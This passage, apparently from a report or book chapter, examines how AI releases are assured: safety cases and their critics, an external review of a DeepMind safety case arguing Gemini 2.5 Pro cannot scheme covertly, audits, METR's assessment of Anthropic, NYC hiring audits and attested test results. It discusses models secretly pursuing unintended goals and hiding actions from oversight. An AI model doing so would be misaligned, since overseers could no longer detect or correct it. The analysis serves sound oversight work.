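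A second argument can help. If the team also had a control case it was 77% confident in, and the two cases were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be about 5% (0.23 × 0.23). That figure is too low if both cases depend on the same testers or the same list of attacks.

A bigger difficulty is that the 95% is somebody's judgement, and for new kinds of attack there is no record to base it on. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reviews methods for calculating such figures and finds little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually offer one example with a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a comparison with past cases.

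Goemans and colleagues therefore state acceptable risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) also does this, describing the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". Using words avoids false precision but also hides disagreement, since one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another may take it to mean one in a million.

Rough numbers are still useful inside a team because they show which doubt to work on. Suppose the coding team is 60% confident that its tests brought out the model's full ability and 95% confident in each of the other claims. Its confidence in the top claim is then 49%. Better testing that raised the 60% to 95% would add 28 points to that figure, while raising one of the other claims from 95% to 99% would add two.

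### When the case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, a defence company, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry.

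The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the accident, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in a passage reprinted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave thought a proper safety case would have been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

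Haddon-Cave later recalled in a speech (*"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary) that the process had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is perhaps the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and elsewhere, she argues that even careful ones are prone to confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop once there is enough to fill the document. In the cyber example, a tester who expects the model to fail has little reason to spend another week trying to make it succeed. Goodhart's law also applies, because a team that can't ship without an approved case has a reason to write a persuasive one.

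Many safety engineers accept at least part of this criticism. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown a safety case free of confirmation bias to be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also find the objection credible. They reject the separate objection that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, because this is not true of safety cases in general.

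But it may be true of AI. Feakins and colleagues criticize most safety-case proposals for frontier models for relying on tests of the finished model. The case that an aircraft is safe rests on choices engineers made throughout its design, as well as on test flights. A comparable case for an AI model would start before training, with decisions such as whether to remove material about weapons from the data. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this, AI safety cases could become the same kind of rubber stamp.

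### Replies to the critics

Defenders of safety cases offer three main remedies: independent challenge, stating doubts explicitly, and updating the case after release. All three have now been tried to some extent with AI models.

#### Independent challenge

The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, so hiring one is not enough. Leveson suggests having people try to show that the system is *unsafe*. Six reviewers did this with a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

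Google's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. Google argued that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm: basic awareness of its own situation, and the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can. It then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

The reviewers found two counter-examples to the first step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. These incidents undermine Google's supporting claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm. They don't prove that oversight would fail to stop a scheming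 model with poor stealth, because both were accidents.

The second step rested on tests, which the reviewers thought gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on Google's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use. They also pointed out that Google had not defined "severe harm" or specified which of its roughly 185,000 employees might use the model. They could not tell whether Google had relied on the safety case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro.

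The same reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, and its clarity helped them find the faults. But they could review it only because Google had published it, which the company's framework does not require, and the review came long after the model's release.

#### Explicit doubts

A good safety case includes the objections to it. In the method Barrett and Fox's team used, an unresolved doubt counts against the claim, so it isn't enough to list the doubt.

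Google listed several doubts about its safety case but concluded that the case would hold for the near future anyway. The reviewers objected that Google had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Listing doubts therefore helps mainly when someone other than the author decides whether the answers to them are good enough.

#### Updating after release

Google's framework allows a safety case to change after release, and any material change goes back to the internal governance function. Anthropic's regular reports serve a similar purpose. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The increase suggests that the company does not write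 these reports only to reassure.

The same report revealed a more basic failure, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Anthropic's filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Any safety case that assumed the filters covered all use would have been wrong throughout that time, however well the filters performed in tests. The gap affected contractors and not the general public, which limits the danger, but whether a safeguard is switched on should be among the easiest parts of a case to verify.

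Updating a safety case also works only if the developer can act on what it learns. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although Goemans and colleagues note that it has strong commercial reasons not to. It can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### What the extra work buys

A sound safety case supports a conclusion about the system in a stated setting and shows which facts that conclusion depends on, whereas a transparency score of 78 supports a conclusion only about the system's documents. If a hospital learned that the summariser had never been given a letter about a child, it could use a good safety case to identify which claims no longer held, but the transparency score would not change.

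Reviewing a safety case takes far more work than scoring documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* scores a model's documentation for less than $0.06. The six reviewers of Google's case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all, and this produced one round of criticism with little input from Google. They needed expertise in safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance. Few companies could staff such a review, and a developer that wants to release a model next week will not want to wait for one. Habli and colleagues note that people in established industries also question whether safety cases are worth their substantial cost.

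Barrett and Fox's team point out that a safety case for a lower-risk system needs less confidence and therefore less work. The hospital company could write a few pages about allergies, children's letters and long letters, and have a doctor from another hospital try to refute the claims. The Nimrod inquiry made a similar recommendation for military aircraft. Its principles, listed in Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, include keeping safety cases succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown".

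Safety cases are harder to compare quickly than scores. Google's case was about severe harm from one model inside the company, while Anthropic's reports cover many models and several kinds of catastrophe. Neither company has to use the other's definitions or accept the same level of risk. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. A hospital choosing between two summarisers could compare scores of 78 and 72 in a moment, but with two safety cases it would have to read both and judge which argument was better.

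## Audits as a basis for release

Google, Anthropic and the companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice each judge their own case for release. In an audit, someone outside the team that built the system makes that judgement by examining the system or its developer against stated criteria. An auditor can also find out whether a model card is accurate.

### Who audits and what they may see

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine a system their colleagues built. In a commissioned audit, the company brings in an outside auditor, agrees on the scope with them and usually pays for the work. A fully independent auditor chooses the questions and needs neither the company's money nor its permission to publish. The University of Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospitals' patients were close to fully independent.

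Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Independent auditors could address this problem, but *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that they typically get only a model's public interface and rarely see its training data or code, while internal auditors can open almost any file.

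For the discharge-letter summariser, whose card we can suppose gives an error rate of 2%, each kind of access would let an auditor confirm something different:

| Access to | What the auditor can confirm | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The card covers its items, and its figures agree with each other | Whether the figures are true |
| The model | The error rate on letters the auditor supplies | Whether the team ran its own test as described |
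| Internal records | The team's test did produce 2%, and the files contain no worse result that the card omits | Why the team made choices that nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Why the team removed letters longer than four pages | What staff have forgotten or would rather not say |

Auditors with access to records can find quite small errors. METR, an independent evaluator, had non-public material when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about risk. METR still agreed that the risk in question was very low, because later evidence from other sources supported that conclusion. A good auditor can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, but a score can't convey that distinction.

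### From criteria to an opinion

The hospital company could run an audit like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree the criteria, such as "every figure on the card matches the test records" and "the model omits an allergy in fewer than one summary in 1,000". If the only criterion is that the card is complete, the auditor will just repeat the reviewer's scoring at a higher price.
2. They specify the exact version of the model, the setting and the documents.
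3. The auditor chooses which claims to check, which files to open and which staff to interview. If the team chooses, it can steer the auditor towards its best work.
4. The auditor tests each criterion and keeps the evidence.
5. The company reads a draft and corrects factual mistakes, but it doesn't get to edit the judgement.
6. The auditor gives an opinion.

Financial auditors give one of four standard opinions: the accounts are sound, they are sound apart from stated exceptions, they are not sound, or the auditor could not get enough evidence to say. These four options would suit a model card well.

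None of these stops a release unless someone gives it that power. The company could make the auditor's signature a condition of launch, a hospital could write the condition into its contract, or a legislature could put it into law. Whoever does so has to decide in advance how to handle exceptions. An unverified energy figure might be tolerable, but an unverified allergy rate should block the release. Lack of evidence should block it too, or a team could avoid a bad opinion by refusing to open its files.

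### How AI auditing developed

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, many of them at Google, describes a five-stage internal audit that borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance. The auditors first define the scope, including the harms the system might cause. They then map who is building the system and whom it will affect, collect documents, test the system, and weigh the results against the company's stated principles. The last stage leads to a plan for reducing the risks or a decision not to launch.

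Auditors gather model cards at the collection stage, so the procedure treats a card as one piece of evidence for a later judgement. A transparency gate would decide release at that stage, before any testing. Raji and colleagues also recognised the main weakness of internal audits, which is that auditors work for the same employer as the people they examine and often share its blind spots.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes much larger audits for the companies that build the most capable models. Outside auditors would use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and examine its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use, as well as the models it sells.

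The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how far a reader can rely on the auditor's opinion, not how safe the company is, so a company could do badly in an AAL-4 audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. AAL-4 will need methods that don't exist yet.

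#### The AEF-1 standard

An assurance level means little if the auditor is beholden to the company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for third-party evaluators, sets out minimum conditions for independent evaluation in its AEF-1 standard. Requirement 2.3 is that evaluators publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes how one nonprofit evaluator protects its independence. Transluce accepts no money that gives a funder editorial control. It holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they or their spouse have a significant financial interest. It also promises to disclose when a developer has paid for an evaluation. As of November 2026, no developer had done so.

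It also publishes its funding sources. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, with nothing from the companies themselves. Readers might reasonably worry about an evaluator that gets 38% of its revenue from people at two of the companies it may evaluate. The policy doesn't remove that dependence, but it lets readers know about it.

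### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The deepest outside examination of a frontier developer so far took place between August and October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that an evaluator can read the material and publish reasoned conclusions.

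METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent about six person-months over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including figures on training compute, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

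METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, one of METR's main measures, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

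Nobody could have established this as well from public documents. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Even with access to those scores, the estimate remained uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

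#### What the August report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

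"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of an acceleration factor of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.2, and a reader had no way to tell which was meant. A reviewer with a checklist would have given Anthropic the point for addressing the subject, and a fact-checker would have found no false statement. METR had to see the number before it could object that the report understated the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future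 models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, though Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

#### The evidence readers can't see

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

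The public has METR's judgement in addition to Anthropic's. This second judgement is valuable because METR has no model to sell, but readers can't check the reasoning behind it. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so review by other experts would be especially helpful.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had described the problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most of the claims are too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones. She accepts that trade secrets will always force some redactions. The Anthropic assessment fell far short of her ideal, but not because of money,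 since an evaluator that refuses all payment can still depend on the company for permission to publish.

The subject probably explains much of the secrecy, because how fast a company's research is going, and why, is closer to a trade secret than how its agents misbehave. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no other redacted information had mattered to its conclusions.

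Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the assessment was worth having despite them, and suggests that Congress subpoena the redacted material. A public authority could read information that should be kept from competitors.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have the tools audited for bias, make public disclosures and notify candidates, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. An outside auditor must examine the tool within the year before the employer uses it, and the employer must post a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

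In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from only 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring its duty. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

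In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The last two commentaries come from firms that advise employers and would gain business from stricter enforcement, so their warnings of a crackdown deserve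 some caution.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so even full compliance would not have made the audits a release gate. Suppose a tool selects 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The auditor divides 30 by 50 and reports an impact ratio of 0.6. The employer posts the figure and may keep using the tool under this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### Pay, scope and later versions

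New York's law is also narrow. The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects every applicant over 50 could still get excellent audit results. Companies can narrow the audits they commission, too. If the hospital company asks an auditor only whether the card's error rates match its records, a doctor cannot learn from a clean opinion whether the team tested the right letters.

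The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are frontier developers, gives outside assessment a modest scope. It describes third parties as a complement to the companies' internal teams, used "where appropriate" to confirm particular claims about capabilities and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, would let the auditor look at the whole company, partly because a narrow audit can miss a problem adjacent to the one it examined.

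A commissioned auditor has a financial reason to please the company, which can hire someone else next year. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the Frontier Model Forum to start a common fund that frontier companies would pay into for assessments. Such a fund would keep an auditor's fee from depending on the company it audits, but only if someone other than the companies chooses the auditors. Charities now pay for much of this work, and the proposal describes their support as unpredictable and too small.

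Dependence on access can put the same pressure on an evaluator as money, because a developer may refuse further access to an evaluator that embarrasses it. No published evidence shows that this pressure has softened a METR report, and METR's reviews of Anthropic have been critical. Still, an auditor with a legal right of access wouldn't have to worry about losing it.

An audit opinion can also go out of date. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model that passed last month may behave differently after an update. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input. METR's review of the July models came out in November. For the summariser, the auditor could name the model's digital fingerprint in the opinion, so that the opinion lapses when the model changes. Small updates would then need a quick recheck of the claims they might affect, and the company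 and the auditor would have to agree beforehand on what counts as small.

### Government access before release

Since June 2026, some American developers have needed something close to government permission to release their best models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs available since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. Those tests were voluntary. An executive order in June proposed a framework, also voluntary, that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. As Just Security explains, the order disclaims mandatory licensing, which the administration could not lawfully create without statutory authority.

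The administration then imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them until July. It also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached a similar view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which also reports that the administration finalised its framework in August without publishing it. By October, Lawfare also described the arrangement as licensing in practice, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

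The federal process is a release gate with real force, which no audit of a frontier developer has had. But it isn't an audit, because its criteria are not public. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, and Axios described a run of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Readers therefore can't tell which standard a model met, as they could from an auditor's opinion. They know only that the model satisfied officials on a particular day, probably about security.

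Officials have some reason for secrecy, since publishing a test of dangerous cyber skills could help a developer train for it or an attacker learn from it. They could still publish which subjects they test and the grounds on which they may delay a release. A federal test of whether a model can attack computer networks would not check whether the model's card is accurate. If the government tested the summariser this way, it might well clear it without anyone checking how it handles allergies.

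### How many claims to check

An audit needn't cover every claim to make a score more informative. Suppose 10% of the claims on a company's cards are false, and an auditor checks ten at random. Each check has a 90% chance of landing on a true claim, so the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

To reach 95%, the auditor needs 29 checks, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047 and 0.9²⁸ is just over 0.05.

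This assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. Real checks are weaker. An auditor may rerun a test on too few letters to notice that the error rate is 4% and not 2%, or may accept a forged record. If a check exposes only some of the false claims it lands on, the auditor needs more of them:

| Share of false claims that a check exposes | Chance that 10 checks find at least one | Checks needed for 95% |
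|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 29 |
| 80% | 57% | 36 |
| 50% | 40% | 59 |

The formula also assumes a very large pool of claims. The summariser's card has only 39, and each one the auditor checks leaves fewer that could be false. If four of the 39 are false and the checks are perfect, ten checks find at least one false claim 71% of the time, and 20 checks do so 95% of the time.

A score of 78 counts the answers on a card, and clean checks make it more likely that those answers are true. Suppose half of a company's cards contain no false claims and, in each of the others, 10% of the claims are false. By the large-pool formula, a card that passes ten checks has a 74% chance of containing no false claims (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35)). After 29 clean checks, the chance is about 95%.

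Random checks are poor at catching a single lie. One team invented an error rate to raise its card's score from 74 to 76. If that is the only false claim among the card's 38, ten random checks will find it only 26% of the time. The auditor should therefore always check the few claims that matter most, such as the allergy rate, and sample from the others. The team must not know which claims are in the sample until it has submitted the final card.

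### Attested results

For some claims, a computer can supply the check. Certain processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to tamper with. The hospital company could use one to produce an attested result, a test figure that comes with signed evidence of how a program arrived at it:

1. The company loads the test program, the model and a set of test letters into the protected area.
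2. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the program, and the program takes fingerprints of the model and the letters.
3. The program runs the test and works out the error rate.
4. The processor signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the result, with a secret key from its manufacturer.
5. A hospital checks the signature and compares the model's fingerprint with that of the model it is buying.

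The team can no longer report 2% when the program calculated 6%, or attach last year's results to this year's model. The company keeps its weights and its patients' letters private. A zero-knowledge proof, which is purely mathematical, can also show that the program calculated the reported result for this model, without relying on a chip maker. For a large model, though, the proof takes far more computing than the test.

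Attestation covers only the calculation. The team could leave out the long letters, use letters the model saw in training, or count a missing allergy as a minor error, and the processor would still sign the result. The team could also run the test on twenty sets of letters and publish only the best result. An auditor can prevent some of this by choosing the letters, or by making the company register a fingerprint of the letters before the first run. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to break the protection on such chips.

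Much of a model card, such as its list of intended uses, is not a calculation. If 15 of the summariser's 39 claims are figures that a program can compute, a person still has to check the other 24 against the records or ask the staff about them.
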